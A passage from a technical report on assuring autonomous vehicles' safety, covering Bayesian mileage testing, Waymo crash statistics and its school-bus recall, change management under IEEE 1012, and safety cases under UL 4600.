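The formula doesn't account for what engineers knew before the test, so it requires the same mileage from a shuttle they spent years carefully verifying as from one an amateur built. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian inference to include the earlier evidence. An assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it as test results arrive.

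This changes the meaning of "95 per cent confidence". In the formula, it means that a vehicle whose rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. In the Bayesian method, it means that the assessor, after seeing the results, believes there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few could justify. Because there are so few failures to observe, arbitrary choices of these probabilities could determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a belief that the assessor can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets its design goal. Of all the complete sets of probabilities that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

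Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths per mile. In the least favourable case, the other 10 per cent is the probability that the vehicle is only just worse than human drivers. The odds in the vehicle's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test must slightly more than double them. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million.

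The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief. At 95 per cent initial confidence, the method would require no testing, so a company has an incentive to choose an optimistic figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of dangerous faults, though a new kind of vehicle may have few comparable systems. The researchers also point to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The shuttle's bumper scanner and emergency stop might support a fairly strong initial belief, except in heavy rain.

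A death during the test makes the claim much harder to support. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, while an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The conservative method needs more miles because it assumes the least favourable case, in which a vehicle that meets its goal hardly ever kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet it.

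Conservative Bayesian inference does not make the billion-hour target practical to test either. With the same 90 per cent belief that the accident rate is 100 times better than the target, the test would still take about 750 million hours, or 860 years for 100 vehicles. Littlewood and Strigini had already concluded that combining different kinds of evidence helps but does not solve the problem at such high levels of reliability. The method is more useful for targets like one accident per million hours, where the same belief shortens the test for 100 vehicles from 3.4 years to about ten months.

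### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
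|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The confidence intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation that uses the approximate crash counts and treats the human rate as known. They therefore reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not possible errors in the human benchmark. Waymo plots its own intervals on charts.

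That benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human figure for crashes causing any injury by assuming that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police, but it does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

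Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company provides data for others to check, but an outside analysis is still valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

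They counted 64 such crashes. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. These results support Waymo's main finding, although the judgements were subjective and the mileage came from Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, so some of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt.

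The apparent size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to busy streets and includes an estimate of unreported crashes, while theirs covers police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in their data was still 76 per cent below the lower benchmark, based on about five crashes.

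The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study that used liability claims instead of police reports and covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models. The age of the cars therefore does not fully explain Waymo's advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it does not rely on any company's mileage. Its findings fit the large reductions that Waymo's researchers reported for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but cannot show how often the vehicles crash.

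Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on surface streets in the cities where they operate. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not establish that Waymo's vehicles are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It also does not settle whether the vehicles are safe enough, which Waymo addresses in a separate safety case.

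### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if the vehicle stays unchanged and no one dies during the test. Waymo says it does not yet have enough mileage for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

A rough calculation suggests that this could soon change. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on comparable roads, which would mean about six over Waymo's total distance. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. If all three were, the difference from six could easily be chance, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 per cent of the time. If none were, the evidence would be much stronger,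 because such a fleet would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of having no fatal crashes. The 50 million miles in the institute's study included no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

Results from one city also may not hold in another. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injury or death over 8.6 million miles, a reduction of 100 per cent from the human rate. Human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over that distance, so zero could be luck. None of the five areas has much snow, and Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

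Conservative Bayesian inference can indicate roughly how much new evidence might be needed in another city. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the assessor started with the 90 per cent belief described earlier. If the assessor is also 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle, Zhao and colleagues calculate that about 19 million further miles without a death would support the same claim there. At 80 per cent confidence, the vehicle would need about 170 million. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying Waymo's results to other companies, so the hospital could not use them as evidence for its shuttle.

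Software updates also limit what test mileage can prove. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the software version the claim covers, whereas Waymo combines crashes from all its releases. By the simple formula, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles on one release without a serious crash to show that the release has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could do this in weeks, but the release would already be carrying passengers.

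## Keeping the evidence valid when the system or its surroundings change

A new software release is the most visible reason evidence goes out of date. Evidence can also go out of date when engineers retrain a network, when a system learns from its own experience, or when the surroundings change while the system stays the same.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Shuttle example | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to gather again |
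|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | The shuttle brakes after two detections in a row instead of three | Separate tests of the detector and the brakes | Tests of the changed code and of everything that uses its output |
| Retraining | Engineers add wheelchair images and train the detector again | Brake tests, requirements and the hazard list | Every test and proof about the detector, and system tests that depend on it |
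| Learning during use | The shuttle adjusts its detector every night | Evidence about parts that the learning cannot alter | Evidence about everything else, after each adjustment |
| Shift in the surroundings | A rehabilitation clinic opens on the campus | Proofs and test results, but only for the conditions they covered | Validation, accident rates, and tests in the new conditions |

A change in the surroundings is easy to overlook because the shuttle itself hasn't changed. Suppose the detector misses one in 2,000 people on foot and one in 50 wheelchair users. When wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of pedestrians, it misses about one pedestrian in 1,400 overall. If the clinic raises their share to 10 per cent, it misses about one in 400. The detector then no longer finds 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians on the road, although it still does in the agreed test set.

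Learning during use causes the opposite difficulty, because the shuttle changes faster than anyone can test it. Two shuttles that each adjust themselves every night produce 730 versions a year. By the end of a three-week track test, each shuttle would have changed about 20 times since the test began.

### Change assessment in IEEE 1012

Under the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, V&V managers assess every proposed change to the system or its software. They identify the requirements it affects, consider whether it introduces new hazards or risks, and determine its effect on the integrity levels. They then add tasks to the plan, or change the scope and depth of existing ones, and decide which completed tasks to repeat.

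Suppose the company wants the shuttle to brake after two detections in a row instead of three, which would make it brake a tenth of a second sooner. The checkers trace this rule to the half-second reaction time and to the hazard of passengers falling when the shuttle brakes for no reason. If each image has a one in 100 chance of a false detection, independently of the others, a shuttle that processes ten images a second gets three false detections in a row about once in 28 hours of driving, and two in a row three or four times an hour. In practice, false detections tend to cluster, so these figures are rough, but they are enough to show that the change needs a new hazard analysis and new system tests. The detector's own image tests remain valid.

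This works because the checkers can trace the effects of a change from one part to the next, and it also depends on somebody proposing the change. Nobody submits a proposal to the V&V managers when a clinic opens or when the shuttle adjusts its own weights overnight. The IEEE 1012 tasks for the operation stage include evaluating new constraints on the system, but someone at the hospital would first have to realise that the clinic affects the shuttle.

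### Why retraining can alter behaviour everywhere

A toy detector shows why engineers cannot confine the effects of retraining to the cases they want to correct. It scores each object on two features, wheels (x₁) and a person-like outline (x₂), and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.8:

**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂**

The weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. A wheelchair user with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 scores only 0.5, so the detector misses them. A simple training step corrects this by adding 0.4 times the example's features to the weights. The weights become 0.4 and 1.2, and the wheelchair user scores 1.0. But the score of a laundry cage with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.4 also rises, from 0.4 to 0.88, and the shuttle starts braking for laundry cages, although the training step included none. The step changes the score of any object that has wheels or a person-like outline. In a real network, millions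 of shared weights can spread the effect to almost any image.

A retrained detector can have a better total score and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old detector missed 10 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set and the retrained one misses 8. If the detectors have only two misses in common, retraining has corrected eight mistakes and introduced six, and the six newly missed pedestrians might all be patients in hospital gowns. The checkers therefore need to compare the two detectors' results for each pedestrian.

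The company could keep more of its evidence valid by leaving the old detector unchanged and adding another for wheelchairs, with the shuttle responding if either detects someone. As long as the computer can run both without delay, the shuttle still recognises everyone it recognised before, so the company would only have to test the new detector and measure false alarms again.

### Whether learning breaks verification and validation

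In *Verification and Validation of Systems in which AI is a Key Element*, Laura Pullum of the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory holds that the high-level definitions of verification and validation stay the same for systems that contain AI. In her approach, engineers treat the AI part as a subsystem and check it and its interfaces as they would any other, but they need methods beyond the conventional ones.

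*Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* (2021) uses systems theory to argue that existing V&V strategies are ineffective for AI systems, because they assume that a system's behaviour stays the same throughout its lifetime, whereas AI systems change their own behaviour by learning. It argues that engineers therefore need new theory as well as new processes.

Both sides want new methods, so they disagree less than they appear to. Pullum seems right about the definitions. It makes sense to ask whether tonight's version of the detector finds 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians, even if the answer may be different tomorrow. The systems-theoretic critique is right that an answer valid for such a short time is of little use to a hospital, but it is too sweeping about AI. Many companies train a network, fix its weights and release it, so its response to a given image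 stays the same until the next release. IEEE 1012 allows behaviour to change, but assumes it does so only when somebody has proposed and assessed a change, and learning during use breaks that assumption.

Engineers can keep some of the evidence valid by verifying limits on what the system may learn. For example, they could let a campus shuttle learn where crowds gather and slow down there, but never let it raise its top speed or delay its braking. A proof that the learning program cannot exceed these limits stays valid whatever the shuttle learns. The shuttle could still learn to drive too slowly to be useful, so the company would have to keep validating it.

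### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses because of a software update that did not directly concern school buses. Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

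An assessment limited to the new prediction method could easily have missed this, because an old feature set the car moving. The assessors would have had to check every decision that used the predictions. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. If that change had been in place before the update, a mistaken prediction could not have made the car move for this reason.

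Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, which Waymo validated and installed in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 15 million miles between mid-September and the start of the fix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions, so counting collisions over that distance would not have revealed it.

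The violations continued after Waymo began installing the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district complained on 20 November of five violations since Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. These may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the district's first 19 recorded violations to 14 November, which was three days before Waymo finished installing the update.

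In early December, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations occurred afterward. A four-hour test can easily miss an occasional fault, and a parking lot lacks the traffic around a bus on the road.

A later incident shows that a problem can persist after a fix removes one of its causes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading pupils. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

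The November fix may have worked as specified that morning, since the car drove on for a different reason. The requirement to stay stopped depends on the remote staff as well as the software, so evidence about the software alone cannot show that it is met. Under IEEE 1012-2004, checkers should ensure that the software keeps the system out of a dangerous state when an operator gives an incorrect input. Waymo might require a second person to confirm a "No" whenever the cameras detect a possible stop arm.

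In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is worrying, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period after the fix may have been much longer. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA had asked for the number of encounters in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the incident totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

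### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, an arrangement Congress wrote into law in December 2022. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the product. In its December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, the FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release changes that follow it without a new submission.

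A similar plan for the shuttle might let the company retrain the detector every three months. Each new version would have to find at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians overall and at least 99 of every 100 wheelchair users. The authority would review the method once instead of reviewing every version, and the company could correct a dangerous weakness without waiting months for permission.

The plan should limit the number of attempts at a test or require fresh test data, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a detector will pass by chance. Finding all 300 wheelchair users in a test supports the 99 per cent target with 95 per cent confidence, by the formula for accident-free driving. But a detector that misses exactly one wheelchair user in 100 still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the company tries 20 such detectors and their results are independent, the chance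 that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. The plan should also compare each version with the one the authority originally approved, because small losses that are each acceptable can add up to a large one.

An approved plan also cannot include tests for effects that nobody anticipated. If Waymo had worked under a plan for improving its predictions, the tests might have measured only how well the predictions matched what other road users did. The August release could have passed them without being tested on a simulated school bus.

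### Monitoring, reporting and recall

Monitoring in service can reveal such effects, and newer vehicle rules require it. The United States already requires companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

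NHTSA can also demand records that connect incidents with changes. Its request about school buses asked Waymo for the software version involved in each incident, every relevant design change since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

A company that discovers a fault can respond before the repair is complete by shrinking the operational design domain to conditions where it still has reason to trust its evidence. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of problems around construction zones. It began lifting that restriction in June 2026, nine days after it started installing new software,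 according to its filing with NHTSA.

Monitoring reveals a fault only after the public has been exposed to it, and only if somebody records the right events. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras that the school district had fitted to all 519 of its buses before the problem arose. A city without such cameras might have had as many violations but known about very few of them.

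### Systems that check themselves

Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a system should check whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. If it has left those limits, or is about to, it takes action to keep the problem from getting worse. They call this "self-certification", but the system does not certify itself again, and the process is different from a car maker's declaration that a vehicle meets the rules.

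The system needs two descriptions to do this. A self model describes the system's components and how each should behave. A safety model lists the assumptions behind the certificate, which engineers can extract from the documents they gave the regulator. On the shuttle, the self model might specify that the camera delivers ten images a second. If the rate falls to five, three detections in a row take 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2. Under the safety model, the extra delay would break the ten-foot rule on wet leaves at twelve miles per hour, and the shuttle could slow to nine.

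A change in the timing of sensor data is easy to detect. Fisher and colleagues point out that it is often harder to recognise a sensor that delivers data on time but has lost its calibration. Recognising this fault requires knowing what correct data look like, and that knowledge may be wrong or out of date.

Engineers therefore have to verify the checker, as they would any monitor and its fallback. They also need evidence that its two models match the real shuttle. If the shuttle learns during use, they must either update the self model after each adjustment, which creates another change to assess, or leave it unchanged and risk false alarms and missed faults. A simple checker that never learns is easier to verify, but it will not react to the new clinic unless somebody has written the expected share of wheelchair users into its safety model.

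## Safety cases and the standards written for autonomous systems

A shuttle can check itself against the assumptions behind its certificate only if those assumptions are written down. Engineers can record them in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is usually a tree of claims, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes. The top claim is that the whole system is safe enough. Engineers divide it into narrower claims and explain why those together support it. They keep dividing claims in this way until evidence, such as a test result, can support each remaining claim directly.

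A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the tree. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose developers claim its battery holds enough charge to complete the flight. The claim may be false if the battery monitor is out of calibration.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If the shuttle stops 8.7 feet from a dummy on the test track, this rebuts the claim that it always stops ten feet away. The company has to change the shuttle or make a weaker claim. If the test set contains only twelve wheelchair users, this undercuts the claim that the detector recognises them. The detector may still work well, but the company needs better evidence.

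### A small safety case for the shuttle

Suppose the company claims that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers around the campus loop in daylight, without snow, at up to twelve miles per hour. Part of its case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians at 66 feet | Test-set results, and a trace from each kind of pedestrian to test images | The test set contains few wheelchair users |
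| The software orders braking within half a second | Model checking and integration test reports | The detector misses several images in a row |
| The brakes then stop the shuttle within 47 feet, even on wet leaves | Track tests | Leaves lie in thick patches that the tests left out |
| If the detector misses someone, the bumper scanner triggers an emergency stop | Emergency-stop tests and the hazard analysis report | Heavy rain blinds the camera and the scanner together |
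| The ten-foot rule suits the people who use the road | Consultation and a field trial | Visitors behave differently once they know the shuttle always stops |
| These claims stay true in service | Field data and change assessments | A new clinic brings more wheelchair users |

IEEE 1012 can supply much of the middle column. Its test and analysis reports support individual claims, and its interface analysis supports the links between them, for example by confirming that the detector and the brakes measure distance from the same point. Anomaly reports belong in the right-hand column because an open anomaly is a doubt the checkers have already recorded. A sound safety case must explain why each open anomaly is tolerable.

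None of the task reports explains why the evidence shows that the shuttle is safe. If the shuttle encounters 200 pedestrians a day and the detector misses one in 1,000, it misses somebody about every five days. The company therefore cannot base its main claim on the detector alone, even though the detector meets its requirement. If the scanner also misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to the detector's, both will miss the same person about once in 14 years. That figure would be meaningless in heavy rain, so the safety case needs another claim, perhaps that staff suspend the service in those conditions.

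### The scope and prompts of UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for assessing the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards body, published the first edition in April 2020. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest on sale in June 2026.

UL (2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The safety case has to cover the "item", which includes the vehicle and whatever else its safety depends on. For the shuttle, the item might include the campus map, the mobile network and the maintenance contract. UL's examples of chaotic surroundings include a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street, the traffic signals have lost power, and injured people are calling for driverless cars to take them to hospital.

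Chapters 5 to 17, the core of the standard, consist of numbered clauses with more detailed prompts beneath them. Ratiu and colleagues list five grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks of the whole item, because a vehicle with hundreds of small risks may still be dangerous. Another prompt requires companies to consider updating their safety indicators whenever they assess a software update.

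*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that, for perception, the draft UL's committee voted on asked for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Reporting both prevents a company from presenting a detector as excellent because it misses nobody when it also stops the shuttle for shadows.

The prompts allow a company to exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but it then has to argue that the exclusion itself creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a company excludes snow but still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. It argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for occasional stops to be acceptable. At the hospital, a shuttle that stopped in its lane might block the ambulance entrance, so the argument would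 also need a claim about where the shuttle stops.

UL 4600 does not cover how well people supervise or take over the driving. If a vehicle is designed to give the driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether it gives all ten seconds but not whether ten seconds is enough. For people in other roles, the safety case must identify what they contribute to safety, but the standard does not specify how to make sure they do it properly. It would therefore have been of limited help with Uber's distracted operator, or with the remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

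### Independent assessment without a pass mark

According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, experts from a company's development team assess the technical substance of its safety case, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor can be an employee of the company, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* also reports.

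This arrangement may be no more independent than the internal IV&V described in Annex C of IEEE 1012. It also leaves the deepest technical questions to the people with the most reason to want a favourable answer, much as delegation did at Boeing. A company can hire an outside assessor, and a cautious hospital would ask for one.

Passing the assessment does not establish that the vehicle meets any particular level of safety. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard sets no acceptable risk levels or pass/fail criteria for safety. UL treats how much risk society should accept as a legal and policy question outside the standard. This is reasonable, because a single risk limit would hardly suit both a tractor in an empty field and a taxi outside a school, and a private standards body has little authority to decide how many injuries the public should tolerate.

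Companies therefore have a lot of freedom. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that UL 4600 defines "safe" in terms of the risk that the safety case treats as acceptable, so whoever creates the case decides what the word means. The shuttle company could set its limit at one serious injury a year, argue soundly that the shuttle stays below it, and conform to the standard. The hospital might not notice, because the assessment report covers how far the company has met the standard but not what the case contains. The company does not have to show the case to anyone outside the company, so the hospital should make access to it a condition of the contract.

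The choice of which events a safety case counts matters as much as the limit it sets on them. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department reported robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, and many involved a car that had stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. A safety case that counted only collisions would treat such a stop as a success even if it delayed a fire engine.

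### Safety indicators in service

UL 4600 uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case, which limits the argument to a given operating environment. Koopman (2025), in the slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether that definition is broken, because the surroundings of autonomous systems change and nobody can define them completely. UL 4600 addresses change mainly through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that the company links to claims in the case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the company has to treat the claim as false and respond.

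Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators are meant to warn before anyone is hurt. UL does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

A useful leading indicator for the shuttle would be how often the bumper scanner finds a person whom the detector missed. The claimed limit in the safety case is one miss in 1,000 encounters. The shuttle has about 5,600 encounters in four weeks, so six misses would exceed that limit. With the rates assumed earlier, the detector misses about four people in four weeks before the rehabilitation clinic opens and about 14 afterwards. The indicator would detect this change within four weeks about 99 per cent of the time, even though nobody had proposed a change for the V&V managers to assess. Even without the clinic, chance alone would push the count to six or more in about one four-week period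 in five. The company would have to keep investigating alarms despite these false ones.

Ratiu and colleagues describe possible responses, from slowing the vehicles or keeping them out of certain streets to grounding the fleet. They also examine how indicators can fail. A claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, for example when rain hides a person from both the camera and the scanner. Large safety cases contain too many claims to monitor, and a warning may come too late.

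They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by recording every accident that no leading indicator predicted. This would expose a poor set of indicators, but only after an accident.

### Prescribed tasks or stated goals

Unlike IEEE 1012, which specifies tasks for a project to perform, UL 4600 specifies topics for the project's safety argument to cover. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), does not define a development process, and the work need not follow the order of its sections. It requires a few specific work products, such as a hazard log, but companies can use any reasonable method to compile the log.

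This freedom is most useful for learned components, where tracing code to a design reveals little. Under UL 4600, the company could instead rely on image tests, proofs about small changes and a second sensor, if it could argue that the combination is strong enough.

Outsiders can easily see when a prescribed task is missing. Anyone with access to the file can check whether a level 4 project performed requirements allocation analysis. But judging whether a safety case's argument is good enough takes an assessor who understands neural networks, brakes and hospital traffic, and such people are scarce. An inexperienced company may also do better with a list of tasks than by choosing its own.

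A company can use the standards together. UL lets conformance with other standards contribute to a safety case, so the shuttle company could carry out the IEEE 1012 tasks and use the reports as evidence. It would still have to argue that those tasks addressed the right risks.

### Persuasive cases with weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that their writers set out to show that a system is safe, which encourages them to look for evidence that supports this conclusion. Nancy Leveson, who developed systems-theoretic process analysis, is a prominent critic on these grounds. A long, well-organised document can then persuade managers and assessors that somebody has dealt with every danger.

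On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the case had missed the dangers behind the fire and left many hazards unresolved. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

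Bad reasoning can be much harder to spot than an unresolved hazard. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone judged safe to fly because gusts are forecast at 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18, although forecasts are not that precise. The shuttle's safety case has the same flaw. On wet leaves at twelve miles per hour, the shuttle needs 65.7 feet to react, brake and leave a ten-foot gap, and its detector works at 66 feet. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves a margin of less than four inches.

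Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can search for defeaters as deliberately as they search for hazards. Gohar and colleagues offer a checklist of seven broad categories, including faulty logic, conditions of use and invalid evidence. Few companies publish their safety cases, so the checklist draws on only six safety arguments in ten papers and probably has gaps. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) adds a standard form for recording each defeater. Its two case studies show that engineers can use the form, but not that it prevents accidents.

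*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, suggests weighing each piece of evidence by how far it supports the claim and how far it supports the opposite, which it calls an antidote to confirmation bias. Suppose the detector finds all 300 wheelchair users in a test. A good detector that misses one in 10,000 would do this 97 per cent of the time, and a poor one that misses one in 100 would do it only 5 per cent of the time, so the result is about 20 times as likely with the good detector. Both detectors might be equally likely to find all of 300 people walking in sunshine, in which case that result should add nothing to the claim about wheelchair users.

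These replies seem right, but they depend on someone wanting to find the weaknesses. A team under pressure can fill in a form with doubts that are easy to answer and choose favourable probabilities. The objection also applies to a file of IEEE 1012 reports, whose readers may assume that completed tasks mean the system is safe. A safety case at least puts that assumption in writing, where a hostile reader can attack it, which is a good reason to give the case to one, preferably someone the company does not employ.

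### Newer guidance on learned components and autonomy

Several newer documents offer more specific help with evidence. They are all voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, concerns the safety of AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, says ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on safety throughout AI development and deployment. It therefore covers more of a system's life than SAE's own document, which concentrates on V&V during development.

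SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes J3321, published on 16 March 2026, as an information report with no mandatory requirements. J3321 covers tools that never run in the vehicle, such as programs that label images, and code or test scenarios written by generative AI. If a labelling program marks wheelchair users as vehicles in both the training and test images, the detector can learn the mistake and still pass every test. SAE identifies a similar danger with generated scenes and tests, which may not properly reflect the real world.

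ISO and the IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, for AI systems in general. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives guidance on formal methods, simulation and other evaluation methods, but does not prescribe one approach for every system. An annex covers calibration, how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the shuttle's detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with 90 per cent confidence, and only 700 are real, it is badly calibrated, and the decision software should not rely on that confidence figure. The draft also warns that tests of driverless cars among human drivers may become outdated as more of the surrounding cars become driverless.

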